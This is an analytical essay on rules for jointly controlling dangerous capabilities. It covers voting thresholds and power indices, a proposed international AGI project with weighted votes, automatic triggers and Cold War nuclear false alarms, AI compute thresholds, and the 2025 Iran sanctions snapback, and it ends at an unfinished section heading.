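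High-stakes decisions reach this point first. Suppose half of the owners' decisions are routine, with θH at 1.2, and half are strikes, with θH at 2. An owner loses the same future cooperation by defying either kind of vote, but saves 1 by defying a strike vote and only 0.2 by defying a routine one. The best workable rules are then as follows.

| Discount factor δ | Routine decisions | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
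| 0.92 or more | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| From 0.72 to 0.91 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.71 or less | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The European Union fits the middle row, since it decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity for sensitive ones such as foreign and security policy. Joint owners of a weapon have a further reason to expect unanimity, because years may pass between decisions on its use, which lowers δ. They could raise δ by putting the weapon under an organisation that also does frequent, useful work, such as sharing sensor data, so that a member who defied a vote would have more to lose.

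Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members tend to agree, because cooperation is then worth more to them and they have more to lose by defying a vote. Compensating outvoted members helps too, but the majority may refuse to pay, and a supporter may vote no in the hope of being paid. If δ is low enough, unanimity remains the best workable rule even with such payments.

The model assumes that members choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, but the Soviet Union already knew its side in 1946. A member who expects to lose most votes gains little or nothing from future cooperation, so threatening to end that cooperation won't make it comply. Powerful members are also harder to punish because they can manage well alone, and Maggi and Morelli suspect that the best rule might then give vetoes only to the powerful members. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*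 (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extended the model to unequal members and found that the best rule gives them different voting weights. Under some conditions, that rule resembles the Security Council's, with power rotating among the lesser members. But Caro-Burnett chose those conditions to imitate the UN's founding, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the council's rule is good.

### If the action does not need everyone

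The results so far assume that the action fails if even one member stays out. Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can succeed without full participation. If members value the future too little, the best workable rule then lets those who voted yes go ahead, provided there are enough of them to make acting worthwhile for them. Opponents stay out, but they can no longer stop the others. The countries that fought in Korea were a coalition of this kind. Compelling opponents to join still requires a high δ.

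This version assumes that members who stay out receive none of the benefit. That suits a common currency better than a defence against asteroids, which would protect every country, including those that refused to help. Even countries that supported the defence would be tempted to leave the work to others. Maggi and Morelli set this problem aside, noting only that it disappears if the burden of taking part is small enough.

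A strike system differs from the model in another way. If A has custody of all the launchers, a strike needs only A's cooperation. The other four owners cannot stop it by refusing to take part, and the target may retaliate against them anyway. Unless the owners build hardware that enforces the vote, the most important question is whether A obeys when it is outvoted.

### Votes and power

Weighted voting lets owners give more votes to members that contribute more or that the system can't work without. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Under majority rule, a member with 51% of the votes decides everything, and the other members' votes have no effect.

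The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's voting power, which can differ from its share of the votes. Members can join a coalition in support of a proposal one at a time in many different orders. In each order, the member whose vote first gives the coalition enough to win is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. If A has three votes, the other four owners have one each, and four votes are needed, A is pivotal whenever it joins second, third or fourth. That happens in 60% of orders, although A has only 43% of the votes. Each of the other owners has 14% of the votes but is pivotal in only 10% of orders.

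On the Security Council, one of the ten elected members is pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! ways to order the eight members who come before it and 6! ways to order the six who come after. Its index is therefore

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have 1.86% of the power, which leaves 98.14% for the permanent members, or 19.63% each. A permanent member has about 105 times as much power as an elected one. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* notes that the council's enlargement in 1965 raised the elected members' combined share from 1.3% to 1.86% but lowered each one's share from 0.22% to 0.19%, because their number grew from six to ten.

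The figure of 105 exaggerates the difference because it treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, show that on that assumption the council's rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with 39 needed to pass. They use a different measure of power, the Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations of votes in which one member could change the result. A permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one by that measure. If permanent members can abstain without blocking, as they do in practice, the ratio falls to about two.

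That last ratio assumes that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which Felsenthal and Machover themselves call debatable. It is also a poor measure of the power to block proposals. In the same calculation, a permanent member can defeat any proposal that would otherwise pass, while an elected member can defeat only 30% of them. All these indices ignore who usually votes with whom. They measure the power that the rules give members before anyone knows the members' interests, so owners can use them to compare draft rules but not to predict votes.

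Spreading power more widely does not necessarily make a group better able to act. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed expanding the UN Security Council to 11 permanent and 14 other members. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) finds that power would have been less concentrated than in the current council under every threshold it tested. One of these rules required all 11 permanent members to agree, which would have more than doubled the number of states able to block a decision alone.

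### A proposal to share control of advanced AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, applies weighted voting to a capability that is not yet jointly owned. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Several governments would own a project to build it, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

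Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea.
- Countries "in good standing", which had agreed to stop training frontier models, would receive 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

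Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. If all the equity carried votes, the rules would work as follows.

| Decision | United States alone | All others together |
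|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Can pass or block | Can neither pass nor block |
| Major, under the draft treaty | Can block | Can block |
| Major, under the main text | Can block | Can block, as can any four founders |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so it would have all of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. For major decisions under the draft treaty, it would need partners with another 14.7% of the votes, and its index would fall to about 69% if many small holders shared the other 48%. The other founders together would have just enough votes, so all nine founders could pass a major decision with 67% even if every other holder opposed it.

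The restraint on the United States may be weaker than these figures suggest, because equity held by companies would not vote. If the two-thirds threshold applied only to voting equity, the United States would start with 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78%, and could take major decisions alone until other countries held more than 11 additional points. It could also rewrite the rules during that time, because the draft treaty classes amendments as major decisions. Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this, so the lack of that requirement in the treaty text is a serious omission.

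The effect of a voting rule also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers the choice of AI company, the release of models and the enforcement of the treaty, but not when to start or pause a training run. The United States could apparently make that decision alone, within some limits set by a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes.

Forethought defends the American majority mainly as necessary for American participation. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it controls completely. A majority holder can also decide quickly, while the higher threshold constrains it on the most important questions. Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications, whose early rules were similar. For important decisions, the United States needed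 the support of partners with 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% after 60 days.

Maggi and Morelli's model supports part of this argument. A country that could build AGI alone has little to fear from expulsion, which is a reason to give it a veto but not to let it decide everything else. In the model, when members are equal, letting one member decide is harder to sustain than the ideal majority rule, because the others gain less from cooperating and have more reason to defect. The eight smaller founders include suppliers of essential chipmaking equipment, so their defection could do damage.

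States outside the founding group have stronger grounds to object. Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It excludes China because it assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, and excludes Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Even if China bought all 23% of the equity on sale, it could not block a major decision. If it stayed out and kept training frontier models, the members could declare it not in good standing and cut it off from all AI-related trade. In 1947, Gromyko made much the same complaint about a control body whose majority the Soviet Union could not trust.

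Outside states that complied would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The same voters would decide who had complied, and a state that had given up its own frontier models would have little power to hold them to the promise. Forethought's best answer is that these states would get even less from an American monopoly. That may persuade countries with no prospect of building AGI themselves, but Chinese companies already train advanced models, and China could decide to keep competing.

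## Automatic triggers and their errors

Owners who distrust a future majority or veto holder can agree on an automatic trigger instead of a vote. They then argue in advance about which condition should activate it.

### The parts of a trigger

An automatic trigger needs a condition, a measurement and a link to action, and it may also have a way to interrupt it, and any of these parts can fail independently.

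- The condition is the fact that should set off the action. It may be an event, such as a missile launch, or a number, such as the 1% chance of impact at which astronomers warn governments about an asteroid.
- The measurement tells the owners whether the condition holds. It depends on sensors, on software and on the people who maintain them.
- The link turns the measurement into action, through a circuit or a standing order.
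- An interrupter is someone who can stop the action before it takes effect.

An automatic trigger responds to a measurement, whether or not the measurement is correct. If the five owners' system fires whenever two sensors report a launch, it will also fire when faults make both sensors report a launch that hasn't happened.

An automatic trigger can include a person who has almost no discretion. In 1980, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the US nuclear bombers. It had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack, according to two senators' report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The crews then boarded their aircraft and started the engines so that they could escape before the missiles arrived. SAC could reverse this step within minutes, which made it more reasonable to act on weak evidence.

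### The case for triggers

Automatic triggers are fast. A Soviet missile launched from land would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine possibly sooner. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reprints a passage in which Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Five governments in different capitals could hardly vote in that time.

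A trigger also protects members from pressure at the moment of decision. If the sixth country threatens to cut off B's gas supply, B has no vote to change. The pressure shifts to the earlier negotiations over the trigger's condition, and to anyone who can interrupt the trigger.

The third argument is that a certain response deters. Suppose a state gains G by breaking an agreement and loses L if the owners punish it. They punish a violator with probability q and, by mistake, an innocent state with probability m. Breaking the agreement is worth G − qL to the state, and keeping it is worth −mL. The state therefore complies if

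(q − m) × L > G.

If a penalty hurts a state five times as much as a violation benefits it, deterrence requires the chance of punishing a violator (q) to exceed the chance of punishing an innocent state (m) by more than 20 percentage points. A council may not reach that difference if vetoes block most penalties. A trigger that punishes 90% of violators and 1% of innocent states easily exceeds it, with a difference of 89 points. But a more sensitive trigger can deter less. If it punishes 95% of violators and 30% of innocent states, the difference falls to 65 points, because complying gives states less protection from punishment.

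All this assumes that someone carries out the penalty. Acheson remarked in 1946 that no sanction is automatic, and this is still true wherever governments have to send the troops.

### Rare threats and false alarms

Suppose a threat occurs on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A sensor detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days, there would be ten threats, of which the sensor would detect 9.9 on average, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right only about 9% of the time. In general, if π is the chance of a threat on a given day, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, an alarm is right with probability

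πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Now suppose the owners require two independent sensors to agree. Together they detect 98% of threats, and both give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. An alarm is then right 99.9% of the time. A shared fault undoes most of this improvement. If a software error makes both sensors report a threat on one day in 100,000, it adds ten false alarms per million days to the 9.8 correct ones, and an alarm is right only 49% of the time.

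| Alarm requires | Threats missed | Alarms that are right | The same, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 9% | 8% |
| Two of two sensors | 2% | 99.9% | 49% |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 99.7% | 50% |

With one sensor and no shared fault, firing on an alarm makes sense only if a missed threat is more than ten times as bad as a false activation. With two independent sensors, it makes sense even if a false activation is 900 times as bad as a missed threat. With the shared fault, it makes sense only if a false activation is no worse than a missed threat. Adding a third sensor of the same kind reduces missed threats but does not fix the shared fault.

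Nuclear engineers use this kind of voting. A reactor's protection system typically measures important quantities, such as pressure, through three or four separate channels and shuts the reactor down when at least two of them show a dangerous reading. A single broken channel therefore can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. To reduce the risk that one fault affects several channels, designers separate the cables and power supplies, and may measure the same danger in different ways.

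Joint owners of a weapon could copy the voting used in reactor shutdown systems, but not the rest of the design. An unnecessary shutdown mainly costs a reactor's operator some electricity sales, so the trigger can be sensitive. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a power failure makes the rods drop and stops the reactor. The owners of a weapon would want a power failure to leave it locked.

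American missile warning in 1980 also relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles. Hart and Goldwater counted the alarms between January 1979 and June 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. If attacks were as rare as in the example, only about one in 730 such conferences would concern a real attack.

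A conference could also begin when the equipment worked correctly. On 14 March 1980, Washington time, the system correctly detected Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands. The White House military assistant William Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980). Officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. The launches were part of a training exercise, but they met the condition for a conference.

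### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Four other false alarms show what can go wrong between a sensor and a decision. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile attacks, handled the first three.

| Date | What failed | Duration | Who stopped the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live warning computers | 8 minutes | NORAD officers |
| 3 June 1980 | A chip corrupted messages about missile numbers | 33 minutes | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon |
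| 6 June 1980 | The same chip, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error | 17 minutes | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported missiles that did not exist | Uncertain | Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer |

In 1979 the test data simulated a full-scale attack. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later summary by the National Security Archive. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that operators could not easily dismiss this as a local glitch because it looked like a real attack and appeared at several command centres. The Air Force history page *November 9, 1979* says that the data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The archive's summary says that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that there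 was an attack, but this is probably a mistake, since NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million, according to the congressional audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

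In June 1980 both kinds of sensor worked, but the device that put NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts was faulty. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. The owners in the example could have the same problem if two independent sensors fed one faulty transmitter.

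Podvig reconstructs the night of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By one account, SAC telephoned NORAD and learned that no sensor had detected a launch. SAC's duty officer sent the crews to their aircraft anyway, two minutes after the first reading. The display cleared and SAC's commander had the engines shut down, but then the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

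NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, apparently to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered routine precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for this escalation.

Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts recognised the error within minutes because their direct displays from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. The last two clues would not have helped in 1979, when realistic data appeared in several places. SAC afterwards changed its instruction to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

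The two senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo that TIME excerpted, that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. But in 1985 GAO told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

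An episode from Gates's memoirs supports the more worried view. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive originally dated the call to 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better.

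SAC's actions on 6 June are harder to excuse, because it sent its crews to their aircraft again although it knew that the system had been producing false messages, and it kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig argues that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person follows a checklist written on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. The evidence supports this for early precautions, but it does not show that officers would have launched weapons as readily, since a launch required many more steps and the approval of senior leaders.

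Another danger was that the Soviet Union might detect the American precautions and respond with its own. When journalists asked Pentagon officials about this risk, one could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Two triggers that are each safe alone can set each other off if one side's precaution meets the other's condition for responding.

In 1983 the new Soviet warning system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Petrov judged the report false and did not pass on the alert, as IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Much of the story comes from Petrov's later interviews, so its details are less certain than those of the American cases. He reportedly reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.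 A trigger set to respond to any launch would have fired despite the small number, although its designers could have required a larger one.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order a response. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a "semi-automatic" nuclear strike under specified conditions. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers deep in a bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

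Most accounts add that the leadership had to switch the system on beforehand, in a crisis. If so, people controlled two steps: switching on the system and launching the command rockets. The machinery checked the conditions in between and passed on the orders afterwards. The officers might have been free to interrupt the process, or they might have been as tightly bound by instructions as SAC's duty officer. Outsiders can't tell without Russian documents. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people and relied on so much automation.

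A false report of approaching missiles, like those of 1980, could have set off a trigger based on early warning but would not have met Perimeter's conditions, which required explosions. Leaders who trusted the system could also wait out an ambiguous warning, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and so lost much of the deterrent effect of guaranteed retaliation. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that the system still existed.

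### Who defines and measures the condition

Each owner has reason to prefer a condition that restricts its rivals more than itself. The debate about slowing AI development shows how hard it is to draft a condition that works. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. The definition has to work even if companies relabel their activities to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would achieve this, but would leave less computing for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some work, and they would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Someone still has to decide whether a project qualifies for an exemption, and that person gains some of the power that the owners gave up when they stopped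 voting.

Whoever controls the measurement has similar power. If A operates the five owners' radars, A can suppress an alarm about an ally or invent one about an enemy. In AI, the companies that a limit would restrict hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to verify such figures. Verification would make the figures more credible, but an evaluator who depends on the company's permission is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of access.

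An adversary can also exploit the condition. If it is public, a state can prepare a missile up to the last step that the trigger ignores. A state can also fake the condition to provoke an attack on someone else. In 1939 Germany faked a Polish raid on its radio station at Gleiwitz to help justify invading Poland. To set off the trigger, a forger has to fool only the sensors, not a council that can ask who benefits. Hart and Goldwater also raised the possibility that false data might confuse operators just before a real attack. Keeping the condition secret would make it harder to avoid or fake, but would also weaken deterrence and make it harder for members' parliaments to check what they had approved.

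### Conditions that go out of date

AI laws often use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a trigger, because developers can estimate it before they know what the model can do. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training, and a reply there points out that the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

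Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

The threshold ages because better methods achieve the same result with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a threshold ten times lower makes up for

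ln 10 / ln g

years of progress. This comes to 3.3 years if the requirement halves annually, but only about 15 months if it falls to a sixth. Legislators who take two years to amend a law could fall further behind with every revision. A very low threshold would last longer, but would cover many harmless models in the meantime.

Outsiders had also overestimated how much computing power Claude models used, and companies usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. Regulators may therefore not notice that a threshold has stopped working until a company tells them. This disclosure went against Anthropic's immediate interest, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, but regulators can't always count on companies to volunteer such information.

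A threshold for single training runs also doesn't count a company's other computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A trigger based on total spending would have captured this growth, but it would also have counted computing that serves customers.

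Other measures have their own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss would capture improvements in methods that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make a model more capable without changing its loss. Testing abilities directly avoids this problem, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

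Owners could make a trigger condition expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. This would force them to review the condition, but it would also let any member with a veto end the trigger by blocking renewal. The owners could instead let a technical body adjust the threshold within limits they set beforehand, which is quicker but makes the choice of experts political.

### Do automatic penalties work better?

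Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that research institutions should be able to veto military uses of their AI work. In an appendix, they add that "automatic consequences prove more effective than discretionary penalties". They base this claim on nuclear non-proliferation, the review boards that approve medical research, and export controls, but give no data comparing the two.

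None of the three cases is clearly automatic. Review boards use their judgement to approve or stop a study. Officials decide on export licences, and the fines that Sahoo and colleagues cite have a maximum of $300,000 per violation but no fixed amount. On nuclear weapons, the IAEA's board votes on whether to report a state, and the Security Council then votes on whether to impose sanctions. Sahoo and colleagues write that violations led to sanctions without further political negotiation, but they concede in the same appendix that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies.

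The paper also notes that the number of nuclear-armed states has grown only from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, although some had predicted 20 to 30 by the 1980s. This suggests the treaty may have helped, but not that automatic penalties were the reason. The paper's mathematical model does not test the claim either, because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable and that actors show exactly as much restraint as the rules demand.

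A weaker claim has better support, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. This fits the importance of q in the deterrence formula. But a reliable court can make punishment more likely than a trigger with poor sensors can, while still examining each case. Sanctions that return unless a council votes to stop them are closer to an automatic penalty, although a government must still file a complaint to start the process.

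## Rules under which action proceeds unless members stop it

In July 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran, under a rule that would bring them back after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A reversed default like this requires an action's opponents, rather than its supporters, to win a vote, so a veto can block an attempt to stop the action instead of the action itself.

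### What reversing the default changes

If every member votes, a reversed default is only another way of writing a threshold. Suppose m of the n members must vote against an action to stop it. The action then goes ahead if at least

k = n − m + 1

members do not vote against it. For the five owners, letting three votes stop a strike has the same effect as requiring three to approve it. If stopping the strike takes all five, any one owner can keep it going, and the owners would act on 41% of false reports.

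The default matters when members abstain or miss the deadline. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of missing the vote and otherwise, as before, approves 90% of justified strikes and 10% of unjustified ones.

| Rule | Real threats missed | False reports acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 votes needed to approve | 27% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 votes needed to stop | 0.3% | 27% |

Unlike the ordinary rule, under which an absent owner in effect votes no, a rule that lets action proceed unless owners stop it counts absence as a yes. It therefore suits urgent actions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as inspections. It is a poor rule for a strike, because anyone who jammed the owners' communications could make the strike go ahead.

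Vetoes make the reversal much stronger. If only a Security Council resolution can stop an action, one permanent member can keep it going by vetoing the resolution, even if the other fourteen members want it to stop. Any seven members can also keep it going by withholding their votes.

### How the Iran snapback works

Iran concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council was to end the sanctions in six earlier resolutions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, without needing a new resolution that Russia or China could veto.

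Resolution 2231, which the council adopted unanimously, solved this problem with a procedure usually called the snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces its text, which sets out these steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
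2. The council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted a draft within 10 days, the council's president must do so.
3. If the council adopts the resolution, the sanctions stay lifted. Any permanent member can prevent this with a veto.
4. If the council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

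The complaining state can stop the process by telling the council within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved. It does not have to prove its complaint. The council only promised to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the deal's advisory board. France or Britain could therefore file a complaint, veto the resolution and bring back the sanctions without anyone else's support. Germany could also file a complaint, but it has no veto, so it would need a permanent member or enough other votes on its side.

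In effect the threshold is one participant, which carries the risk of false activation that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The resolution limits the harm somewhat by not penalising companies for legitimate deals they made with Iran before the sanctions returned. Iran also warned that it would treat a snapback as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, which gave the other participants a reason not to complain lightly.

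A mistaken snapback would be hard to correct, because lifting the sanctions again would require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

Resolution 2231 also had a reversed default that favoured trade with Iran. States that wanted to supply certain nuclear goods needed a recommendation from a commission of the deal's participants. The council was deemed to approve the recommendation unless, within five working days, it adopted a resolution rejecting it. A permanent member that supported a sale could therefore have vetoed an attempt to stop it.

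The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It argued that it was still a participant because the resolution named it as one. Most of the council disagreed, and the council held no vote. When the United States declared the sanctions restored, almost no other government went along. The resolution made a complaint very powerful but provided no way to settle who could file one.

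### The snapback of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the council on 28 August 2025. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, which would end the right to complain. France argued that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

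On 19 September the council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so nobody needed a veto, and the vote did not test whether one permanent member could restore sanctions against the wishes of all the others.

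If action had required members' approval, as it ordinarily does, the same opinions would have produced the opposite result. Nine votes would have been just enough to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them.

Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, citing an agreement Iran had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran still had not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the extension failed on 26 September by the same count, four to nine with two abstentions. The 30 days had set a deadline for bargaining, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. Britain said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the process was complete on 28 September and six resolutions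 were back in force.

### The dispute over its validity

The Russian representative told the council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no right to use its penalties, while China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018. According to a United Nations transcript of a later meeting, Russia argued that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the council had taken no other decision on the matter.

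The text of the resolution favours the European side. It requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance, and it encourages states to use the deal's own dispute procedures but doesn't require it. The October expiry also does not happen if the sanctions have already returned. The rule was designed to work without a further council decision, so Russia's point that the council took no other decision carries little weight. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is more serious, because states often resist letting one side break a bargain and then enforce it. But the resolution does not require the state enforcing the deal to have kept it, and Russia, whose ambassador praised the "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements, voted for it.

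No court has ruled on the snapback, so governments that reject it can go on acting as if it had not happened, much as they could ignore a vote they had lost.

### Sanctions without monitors

The snapback restored the legal duty to apply sanctions, but no one could monitor them until the council made other decisions under its ordinary rules. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes what happened to the sanctions committee.

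| Decision | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | They return unless the council votes otherwise | Restored, though Russia and China deny it |
| Discuss the committee's work in March 2026 | Nine votes, no veto | Approved, 11 to 2 |
| Adopt the committee's report | Consensus in the committee | Russia and China objected |
| Appoint eight experts to monitor compliance | Consensus in the committee | Russia and China objected |
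| Extend the experts' mandate in September 2026 | Nine votes, with the veto | Russia and China vetoed it |

The council could thus discuss the sanctions but not monitor them. The committee did not meet between late September 2025 and early June 2026, and had no agreed chair. The National reported that the dispute over who should lead it helped delay the council's other committee appointments. The expert panel had existed only on paper for a year when Russia and China ended its mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

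States have applied the sanctions unevenly. The European Union reinstated its matching measures on 29 September 2025. The UN committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, which suggests that some governments or banks treat the freeze as binding. The committee objected to none of them, while Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. The United States, a party to the dispute, accuses Russia of breaching the sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, an American government broadcaster. The panel that might have checked this accusation never began work.

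The British ambassador told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that the sanctions still bind every UN member, though the loss of the panel makes them harder to enforce. Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel of Experts Veto* (2026) also quotes the ambassador as warning that the IAEA could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The snapback has not made Iran return to its commitments so far, but the war that began in February 2026 makes it hard to judge the effect of sanctions alone.

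### Inspections under two treaties

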